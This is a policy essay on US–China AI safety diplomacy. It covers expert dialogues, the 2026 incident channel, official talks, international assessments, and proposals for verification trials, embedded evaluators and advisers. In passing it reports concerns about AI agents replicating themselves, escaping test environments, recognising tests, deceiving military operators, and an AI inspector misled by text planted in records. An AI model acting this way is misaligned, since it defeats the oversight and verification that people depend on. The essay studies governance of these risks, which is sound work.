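The case that experts influenced a policy is stronger if the idea appeared among experts first, then appeared in an official text, and there is evidence of who carried it from one to the other. Evidence of who carried it matters because experts and officials can use the same words after borrowing them from a third group.

The Beijing red lines do well on the first two. In May 2024, two months after the dialogue, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement at an AI summit in Seoul. They recognised that severe risks could come from models that replicate themselves "without explicit human approval or permission". The scientists in Beijing had used the phrase "explicit human approval and assistance". The United States signed the Seoul statement, but China did not.

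It is less clear how the idea got from Beijing to Seoul. Bengio could have carried it, because he led the scientific report that governments received before the summit. But the ministers used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", which came from American evaluators who had been testing models for this ability since 2023. The ministers could have taken the whole idea from those evaluators.

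The influence of these statements is easier to trace in China. In September 2024, the Venice signatories called for "early-warning thresholds". Five months later, the same phrase appeared in the founding document of CnAISDA, the body that represents China abroad on AI safety. Yao, Xue and Fu signed the Venice statement and were among the experts behind CnAISDA, so they could have brought the idea there themselves. But CnAISDA cannot impose thresholds on Chinese companies.

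Governments have taken up the scientists' list of dangers and some of their vocabulary. But neither the United States nor China has made the five prohibitions law, and the two countries have not agreed to them in a treaty.

### Who thought of the incident channel?

The incident-warning channel went further. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is Trump's term for AI). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government confirmed it the next day.

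For two years, experts had been asking governments to communicate with each other about AI incidents. The Venice statement called for incident reporting between national authorities. In May 2026, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University both proposed ways for the US and China to do this, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao particularly feared that one government would mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

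After the visit, Elmgren and Koh proposed a new channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They considered the existing lines inadequate because the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, and Chinese officials did not answer the leaders' hotline after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. Elmgren and Koh wanted civilian agencies with technical staff to run the new channel, and to use it routinely so that it would work in a crisis. It would cover malfunctions, thefts by third parties and losses of control. Participation would be voluntary, and governments would deal with deliberate state attacks through other channels.

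Some of this language resembles a later American proposal. Elmgren and Koh had chosen the word "notification" because "reporting" sounded like regulation. In September, American officials sought a "notification mechanism", according to Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the official who described the proposal.

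But officials were already thinking about the problem before Elmgren and Koh published. OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) collects press reports from 7 May that both governments wanted a mechanism for managing AI crises. Hotlines between rivals are also not new, as Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963. Elmgren had met officials in China in April, but there is no public evidence that Bessent's staff used his design.

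The case that the experts shaped the channel is therefore stronger than the case that they invented it, but it still depends on how the governments build it. In their brief announcements, the governments did not say which agencies will answer or what counts as an incident. Just before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* also recommended shared definitions, regular meetings and a joint review after each incident. If the governments adopt these less obvious features, the case for the experts' influence will be much stronger.

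### How do these meetings compare with Pugwash?

| | Pugwash and its offshoots | IDAIS | Brookings–Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Conferences since 1957; Paul Doty's smaller group met for ten years | Five dialogues, 2023–2026 | 14 rounds, 2019–2026 |
| Confidentiality | Private discussions, published findings | Private discussions, published statements with names | Private discussions, occasional reports and a glossary |
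| Technical depth | Papers on subjects such as missile defence | Principles, proposals and examples of model behaviour | Definitions and limits for military uses |
| Standing at home | Western scientists with government ties; senior members of the Soviet Academy | Stronger in China than in the United States | Former American officials; Chinese security scholars |

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue already compares well with Doty's group on continuity. It has continued through a pandemic and changes of American president, and participants have had seven years to learn which of their counterparts' objections are serious. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, says progress can come suddenly after meetings that seemed to produce nothing.

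AI experts find it harder to discuss technical detail than Cold War physicists did. IAPS warns that unofficial talks could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal how advanced a country's systems are. Physicists could discuss seismology more safely because they could explain how to detect an explosion without explaining how to build a bomb. An AI researcher who describes a test for dangerous abilities may also reveal how to bring out those abilities.

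The bigger weakness of IDAIS may be that its Chinese participants have more political standing than its Western ones. Fu and Xue have official ties in Beijing. Bengio and Hinton are world-famous, but they work in Canada, and the American signatories are mostly professors with no known access to Trump. Kahl knows the Pentagon well, but he served the previous administration. By contrast, the Americans who went to Pugwash conferences in the 1960s had colleagues on a White House committee.

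### Is agreement among the convinced worth much?

Bengio, Hinton and Russell had publicly warned about extreme risks before they signed an IDAIS statement with Yao, who shares their fears. LeCun and Andrew Ng, who don't share those fears, have signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. A critic can fairly object that the organisers gathered people who already agreed and then announced a consensus, and that signing committed nobody to anything.

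Hass has met a broader scepticism, inside and outside government, about whether people without office can achieve anything in such talks. R. David Edelman, another participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, replies in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies. Outsiders can look for areas where the two countries' policies might overlap, and governments can deny any connection with the results. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports Ya-Qin Zhang's claim at the Venice dialogue that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations, though he does not name a policy.

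Edelman's reply works well for the incident channel, where experts had a usable design ready when the governments wanted one, but it doesn't address the complaint about who attends. The organisers can still say that even people with the same fears find it harder to agree across a rivalry than within one country. Cai, for example, wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing models, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into a system that the United States designed alone.

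The IDAIS statements are weakest where agreement would require concessions. Fu and Bengio both signed the Venice statement, although they disagree about open-source models. Its signatories called for monitoring models after release and for ways to shut down a model that someone uses outside its intended setting. A developer can do neither reliably once other people have downloaded the weights. The statement does not mention this problem, so a minister could not tell from it whether Fu and Bengio would let a company publish a powerful model's weights.

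## What part do scientists play in official AI talks and assessments?

Scientists have had little visible part in the official US–China talks on AI, which diplomats, security officials and trade negotiators have led. Scientists write the main international assessments of AI, but those assessments make no policy recommendations. Both roles differ from that of the delegates to the 1958 Conference of Experts, who had to design a monitoring network for a nuclear test ban.

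### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and announced no agreement afterwards. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

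Singer (2026) also describes a mismatch in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He writes that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Geneva meeting was about military uses of AI, so even well-informed Americans disagree about what their side went there to discuss.

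The description "technical" also fits the American leaders only loosely. Chhabra and Center were national security officials who specialised in technology, not AI researchers. The Chinese delegation, under the diplomat Yang Tao, included officials from the science and industry ministries. The delegations' instructions were probably a bigger problem than their membership, since a Chinese computer scientist ordered to bring up export controls would have done so too.

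In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. Each government had its own reasons for the policy, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. The statement covers only the decision to fire, so both countries remain free to use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets. It also provides no way to check what either country does. The leaders could make this promise without scientists because it contained nothing to measure.

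### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI, but the two sides described the purpose differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry said the dialogue should promote AI development and improve AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

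The next round took place in New York on 20 September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Axios had reported that the two would meet for several hours and also discuss trade and rare earths. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism.

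Neither government seems to have gone to New York seeking limits on AI development. The Trump administration had rejected American companies' calls for a slowdown, and the Chinese foreign ministry had warned that week against spreading panic. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent told CNBC afterwards that he wanted protocols on runaway agents and non-state actors. He blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

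When Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments announced the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Their accounts differ mainly in wording. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and that the dialogue would meet again by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept the term "artificial intelligence" and said the next round would be in November.

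In mid-November it was still unclear which incidents would justify an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). One explanation is that time was very short, so the governments planned to work on specifics in November. Someone involved on the Chinese negotiating side says this in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China–US AI dialogue discuss in November?") by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to CCTV.

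The same article lists questions the governments would have to settle:

- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control?
- Which incidents must a government report, and how quickly?
- What information should it share?
- What happens if it fails to report?

AI researchers could help a good deal with the first three. Trade negotiators have no particular expertise in any of them, except perhaps the last.

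### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said the dialogue there would include sharing ways to test models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The main AI news came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. But he described the agreement in two ways, saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A warship's automatic gun that shoots down an incoming missile would break the first, broader rule but not the second.

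Xinhua's account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. That principle could include weapons, so the account is compatible with Bessent's more specific claim but does not confirm it. Xinhua also used "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's, which casts some doubt on the White House's statement that China had adopted the new name. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

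Xinhua names four senior Chinese political figures who attended, including He Lifeng and the foreign minister, Wang Yi. The list is incomplete, so a technical adviser may also have attended.

It is unclear whether the two governments also held a separate technical round in November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions one. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), with a photo caption that still described the next round as due that month. Abiri wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would be a good subject for a technical round.

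### Why does the Treasury lead?

A senior American official told Axios that it made sense for the Treasury to lead because Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, are the main officials on China. Fudan University similarly explains in an analysis of the Beijing summit that the 2024 talks went through diplomatic and scientific channels, but trade negotiators now meet more often and have a more stable relationship. China made a matching choice. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry in October when the dialogue would meet, its spokeswoman suggested asking the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily.

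The Treasury also has its own reasons to care about AI. Bessent has warned that attackers could use it against American banks on a large scale. According to Brookings, Executive Order 14409 directed his department to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can coordinate the search for software flaws.

This arrangement should help the talks continue, because Bessent and He also meet on other business and both can reach their presidents. The Geneva officials had no such regular contact, and their dialogue stopped after one round.

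An AI dialogue inside trade talks can easily become part of a trade deal. Fudan University expected the talks to lean towards trade issues, including export controls. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the two subjects apart, which is hard when the same people handle both. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent defended chip restrictions in the interview where he announced the military understanding.

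The Treasury also has to rely on other departments for the technical findings Bessent can use in a negotiation. The American government's main AI testers work at the NSA and at NIST's testing centre in the Commerce Department. A treasury secretary can agree to set up a hotline without the testers' help, but he would need it to decide which events should prompt a call.

### How modest should the talks be?

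MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from government agencies to meet often and share their methods, without bargaining over concessions. They would begin with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause disasters in critical infrastructure. They borrow Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each country adopts the safeguards it thinks are wise, whatever the other does. Red lines could come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

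Others are more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as model theft and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July that even Triolo's plan was more than anyone could reasonably expect. By the end of September the governments had agreed on the simplest part of that plan, a way to contact each other, but not on any red lines.

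The modest approach makes sense for now because neither government could reliably check a limit on the other's training runs, so it would have to trust a rival's word. A better way to test models is useful even if the rival cheats. The two countries also have results to compare. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has run its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's.

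Singer thinks specialists should compare ways of organising red teams, but withhold specialised biological knowledge and the prompts that extract sensitive data from a model. He wants the American government to consult AI developers on what is safe to share. This would give company researchers a way into official diplomacy, although officials would have to watch for advice that serves the companies' own interests.

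The specialists would also struggle to study the same models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing helps about 150 organisations in 15 countries protect their systems against the kind of attack its Mythos model makes possible. It includes no Chinese institutions, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Physicists from rival countries could not inspect each other's bombs either, but they could compare recordings of the same earthquake. Testers in Washington and Shanghai could do something similar with open-weight models, by downloading the same one and checking whether their methods give the same results.

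The main weakness of parallel action is that it produces only what each government would have done anyway. It cannot produce a safeguard that both governments would accept together but neither would adopt alone, such as delaying a powerful model while a rival catches up. Modest exchange is therefore a sensible first step, and probably the only one available, but it does not prepare either government for an agreement that requires concessions.

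### Three assessments by scientists

Scientists have a more formal role in assessing the evidence on AI. The table compares the three most prominent international efforts.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN scientific panel | Singapore Consensus (first edition, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scientists | Britain appointed the chair, Yoshua Bengio; he leads more than 100 experts, and governments nominate an advisory panel | The UN General Assembly appoints 40 members whom the secretary-general recommends | Organisers invited them to a conference that Singapore's government hosted |
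| Policy recommendations | None | None | Research priorities only |
| Government backing | More than 30 countries and international bodies, including China but not the United States | 117 states voted for the members, including China; the United States and Paraguay voted against | Singapore's, as host |
| Approach to uncertainty | Reports where experts disagree, and the danger of acting either too early or too late | Warns that clear evidence may come too late to act on | Turns gaps in knowledge into research tasks |

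The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. Governments' nominees comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts on weak evidence may adopt a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared. They report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and they do not take a side. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

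The UN panel covers more than safety. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, and its members have a three-year mandate. According to Brookings, their preliminary report of July 2026 has seven parts, on subjects from the science of AI to democracy and child safety. They estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. They also find that the amount of software work agents can do doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

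Bengio and Ressa chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. The General Assembly had already asked for reports that were relevant to policy but did not prescribe it. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues still argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report failed to establish the panel's independence.

More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the April 2025 conference that led to the first Singapore Consensus. They included staff of leading American AI companies and researchers from Chinese universities. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. They also looked for research that rivals would have reason to share, including ways to verify agreements. They addressed their advice to scientists and their funders, so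 it offers little help to ministers deciding what to sign.

Bengio leads two of these efforts and contributed to the third, which helps keep them consistent. People at a July 2026 meeting that Brookings summarised thought the big reports had helped international forums converge on a list of risks. But three documents from overlapping groups are weaker evidence of agreement than three from separate groups. A sceptic such as Yann LeCun could also attribute the common themes to Bengio's well-known views.

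### Can a summary of evidence do the work of a design?

The experts of 1958 had to commit to specific figures, which gave the diplomats something definite to argue about. An assessment can simply describe what researchers know and how confident they are. It could report to the American and Chinese governments that AI agents have broken out of test environments, but someone else would have to decide whether an escape that harms nobody deserves a call to Beijing, and whether the developer has an hour or a day to tell its own government. The designers of an alert channel also have to choose how much uncertainty to accept, because officials will start to ignore the channel if the threshold for an alert is too low, and the warning may come after the damage if it is too high.

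The ban on recommendations has benefits, however. China can endorse a description of the evidence without accepting an American or British view of what to do about it. The ban also protects the authors' technical authority, because a government has less reason to reject facts that don't come with a policy it dislikes.

Assessments can shape policy directly when a treaty requires governments to use them. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy ozone, requires its members to review their controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. Those experts could influence the next limit because governments had already agreed to set limits. AI has no such treaty. The UN panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

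An assessment therefore cannot replace experts instructed to design an agreement, although it could save them time. Negotiators who accept the International AI Safety Report would not need to argue over whether models can recognise when they are being tested. They would still need people to write the rules for the incident channel, and the reported terms of the September agreement do not assign that job to a joint group of scientists.

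## What would give AI experts comparable authority and access?

### A standing US–China technical group

The September agreement left the technical rules for the incident channel unwritten. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposes a working group that could write them. Officials, scientists, company staff and safety organisations from both countries would meet regularly. American AI scientists would gain a mandate from their own government and counterparts whom Chinese officials listen to.

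The group would start by finding out what China meant when it suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. The think tank also wanted the Americans to brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, wants the official talks to also cover verification, specifically which methods each country would use and whether they would check each other or rely on a third party.

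In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing group of seismologists, the Group of Scientific Experts, to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. Its members came from governments. The group ran three large trials, and the last grew into the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. This let scientists test whether a ban could be verified before their governments had agreed to one.

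A group like this costs little beyond salaries and travel. The main risk is that delegates would repeat their governments' positions, as they reportedly did in Geneva in 2024. If the questions were written and agreed in advance, a delegate could still raise export controls, but it would be obvious that he had not answered. The experts should also be free to say they do not know, rather than commit themselves on thin evidence as the Geneva experts did in 1958.

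### Public money for verification research

AI experts have no instrument that both governments trust, and few people are trying to build one. The Institute for Progress says that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It wants the US government's testing centre, CAISI, and the AI industry to lead a consortium that would pay research teams, lend them hardware and offer prizes. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which few universities could afford but is less than OpenAI spends on compute in a day.

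The institute also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund working prototypes. The agency funded similar work on detecting nuclear tests through Project Vela, which paid for detection satellites and standard seismographs in about 60 countries. University scientists could then study underground explosions with their own data.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argued in June 2026 that AI researchers must help lead arms control for military AI. They say that arms control has reduced past dangers, but that diplomats and inspectors can't tell whether a military AI system would deceive its operators or escalate a crisis. In their view, only AI researchers could define such failures precisely enough for a treaty. They would apply compute limits to military systems first, because they expect compute to predict danger better in those systems than in general-purpose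 models. This is still a hypothesis, which they want researchers to test.

Fujimoto and Benz also raise the best argument against their own position. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a verification system, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons, and they expect military AI to be even harder to check. Defence contractors already build on general-purpose models, so inspectors would struggle to tell where a military system begins. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make a military limit easier to enforce.

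They also suggest that AI systems might take part in epistemic communities themselves. The Institute for Progress proposes a more limited version, in which an AI inspector reads a rival's secret records, reports only whether the rival broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. The two countries would first have to find a model they both trusted, and a cheater could plant text in the records to mislead it.

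China might also distrust any tool the American government had paid for. The institute concedes this but thinks speed matters more than foreign support at this stage. Letting Chinese experts try to defeat the tools would be one way to earn that support later.

### A joint trial at a neutral site

The Institute for Progress has designed a contest that comes close to this. Each team gets a small computing cluster and signs mock agreements about how to use it. Teams win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. The institute suggests national AI institutes and companies as competitors. The following example adapts the idea for American and Chinese teams.

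Suppose Singapore hosts 512 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw about half a megawatt. The American team declares that it will train one language model for 14 days, and the Chinese team checks that it does. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, the run takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than GPT-3 needed in 2020. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing costs about $344,000. The Americans use published code and data, so the model is years behind the frontier and not worth stealing.

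The Chinese inspectors attach power sensors, record a hash of the network traffic and pick stretches of the training log to re-run. Re-running 1% of the work would take the whole cluster just over three hours.

If the Americans always kept their word, the trial would measure only false alarms. The hosts therefore choose 168 of the 336 hours by lot and secretly tell the Americans to hide an extra job in each. After the run, the inspectors say which hours they think were honest. The hosts know the answers, so both teams can calculate error rates, much as seismologists did with explosions of known yield.

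If the inspectors catch all 168 hidden jobs, and each job is an independent test, they can be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than 2 per cent of similar jobs. If the Americans hid only one job a day, 14 in all, and the inspectors caught every one, the miss rate could still be almost 20 per cent at the same level of confidence. Both figures apply only to the tricks that the Americans tried.

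In a second round, the Chinese team trains a model on Huawei chips and the American team checks. The power methods have mostly been developed on Nvidia hardware, and using them unchanged on Chinese chips could repeat the mistake of applying Nevada's yield formula to tests in Kazakhstan. The American team might need its government's permission, because the Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips could break US export rules.

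| | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Would reveal | Ways to hide work on Nvidia chips, and the signals it looks for when inspecting | How Huawei chips draw power, ways to hide work on them, and its own inspection methods |
| Would learn | How often its methods fail on Chinese hardware | Whether it can check an American declaration without seeing company secrets |
| Would still doubt | Whether China has other chips that it has not declared | Whether American companies would allow the same sensors in their own data centres |

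Each team would also suspect the other of holding back. A government that planned to cheat on a real treaty would not use its best trick in a trial, whatever the prize. The institute accepts that no mock contest could match what a determined state would attempt. Success with 512 chips also would not prove that the methods work on 29,000, or show whether a declared model is dangerous.

A more awkward problem is that both countries would learn from the trial which signals to disguise. But both would have to approve the equipment used under a treaty, so the treaty could hardly rely on a method that fails as soon as the other side understands it. If the trial exposed such a weakness, diplomats would at least know not to sign a limit that depended on that method.

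### Guaranteed access for independent researchers

Outside researchers now study unreleased models only when a company invites them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would require each frontier developer to hire at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's own tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would ensure that evaluators had funding and enough access. Anthropic also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Illinois has already taken a step towards guaranteeing access with a law that requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

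These measures mainly help professional auditors. University researchers could gain access under a rule like the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to give data to researchers a regulator has vetted. For AI, a public body would choose the researchers and approve their questions, while the model stayed on the company's servers. The main costs would be staff time and compute. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI in its investigation at OpenAI.

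Companies have a serious reason to resist full openness. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so it would show this material to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions. Other scientists would have to take the evaluators' word for much of the evidence. A second, separate team with the same access could check the first, as Livermore could check Los Alamos, but more people would then know the company's secrets.

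### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that evaluators work inside AI companies all year round, as supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Embedded evaluators would report incidents, check that the company kept its promises, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. They would have the inside knowledge that METR lacked when it investigated the behavior of OpenAI's agents. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish its risk assessments.

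On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would make every frontier developer do the same. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the full plan:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
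3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The plan would slow companies down as well as cost them money. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on future models, and it has delayed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment.

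Critics object to Amodei himself as much as to his plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race. In November, ABC News reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

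A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress gives the critics better evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. The November plan is broader because it refers to any "unacceptable risk to the public".

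Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The plan also doesn't depend on his motives, as long as someone else chooses and pays the evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run these assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

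Evaluators at an AI company would also need an agency willing to act on their reports. In banking, for example, the Federal Reserve found after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Cleared advisers with no stake in the companies

Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". The most detailed plan for this comes from the Institute for Progress, which wants CAISI to have 184 staff, at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. CAISI could also place staff inside the companies. The budget comes to about $457,000 per employee, but it must also cover equipment and all other expenses, so CAISI still could not match the industry's top salaries.

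Part-time advisers would be cheaper. Since 1960 JASON, a group made up mostly of professors with security clearances, has studied technical questions for the US government. Its members keep their university jobs, so an official who dislikes their advice cannot end their careers. An AI version could read classified test results and tell the president when a company or an agency had drawn the wrong conclusion. Officials can still cut off such a group. In 2019 the Pentagon let JASON's contract lapse, and the nuclear weapons agency had to step in.

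The people who best understand frontier models often own shares in the companies that build them, and a rule against financial interests might exclude them. Federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and it can let them defer tax when they sell shares to comply. Company researchers could therefore sell their shares and join the government. Those who hope to return to the company afterwards are harder to deal with, although a ban on going back for a year or two would help.

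### A lasting series of meetings

In July 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the State Department, and Fadi Chehadé, who once ran the body that coordinates internet addresses, called for a new Pugwash movement devoted to AI. *AI's Pugwash Moment*, their article in Project Syndicate, invites scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians "from every continent" to agree on a framework for governing AI. It notes that the original movement began with 22 scientists. The new group would be more representative, but its size and variety would make it harder to work through a technical paper or argue in private.

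The Arms Control Association's July 2026 article proposes a narrower series. Its three authors want "anticipatory arms control", which seeks restraint before a technology is in military use or has become hard to restrict. For example, it may be too late to redesign an AI system once nuclear planners rely on it. They also want to influence choices inside AI laboratories, such as whether and how to release a model, because these can come before governments have any rules.

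The series began in April 2026, when more than 100 experts met near Asilomar in California to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The organisers then published seven principles, such as keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control. They plan to hold a second conference in April 2027 in partnership with the UN's disarmament research institute. Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed the continuing process.

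The original Pugwash organisation has also taken up AI. In July 2026 it brought 20 specialists together in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The next day it helped open a much larger conference near Rome, which included Nobel laureates, religious leaders and people from the AI industry, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). Nuclear experts could also connect the two fields by inviting AI company staff to their existing unofficial dialogues, as Jones (2025) recommends in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*.

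Meetings would cost the least of these proposals, but they are also the easiest to waste. Almost anyone could endorse the first Asilomar principle, that AI must protect human survival. The organisers accept that they must reach people who are not already convinced, since many companies and investors do not see nuclear and biological restraint as their job. The example of Paul Doty's group suggests that a few well-connected people who meet for years and bring technical papers would work better than a large assembly.

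### Would technical exchange help a rival?

Sharing safety tests with Chinese experts could also spread dangerous abilities. The Center for American Progress answers this objection only for research on keeping AI under control. It argues that such research gives no lasting competitive advantage, and that a country that hides its best methods makes a rival more likely to lose control of a model. It would consider publishing some of this work even if China did not respond. However, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product.

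American officials faced a similar choice over the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider such locks too. He could explain the principle without handing over the designs.

Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, says talks also help Washington see where Chinese AI is going and understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials who read her remarks will have a reason to say little in the talks.

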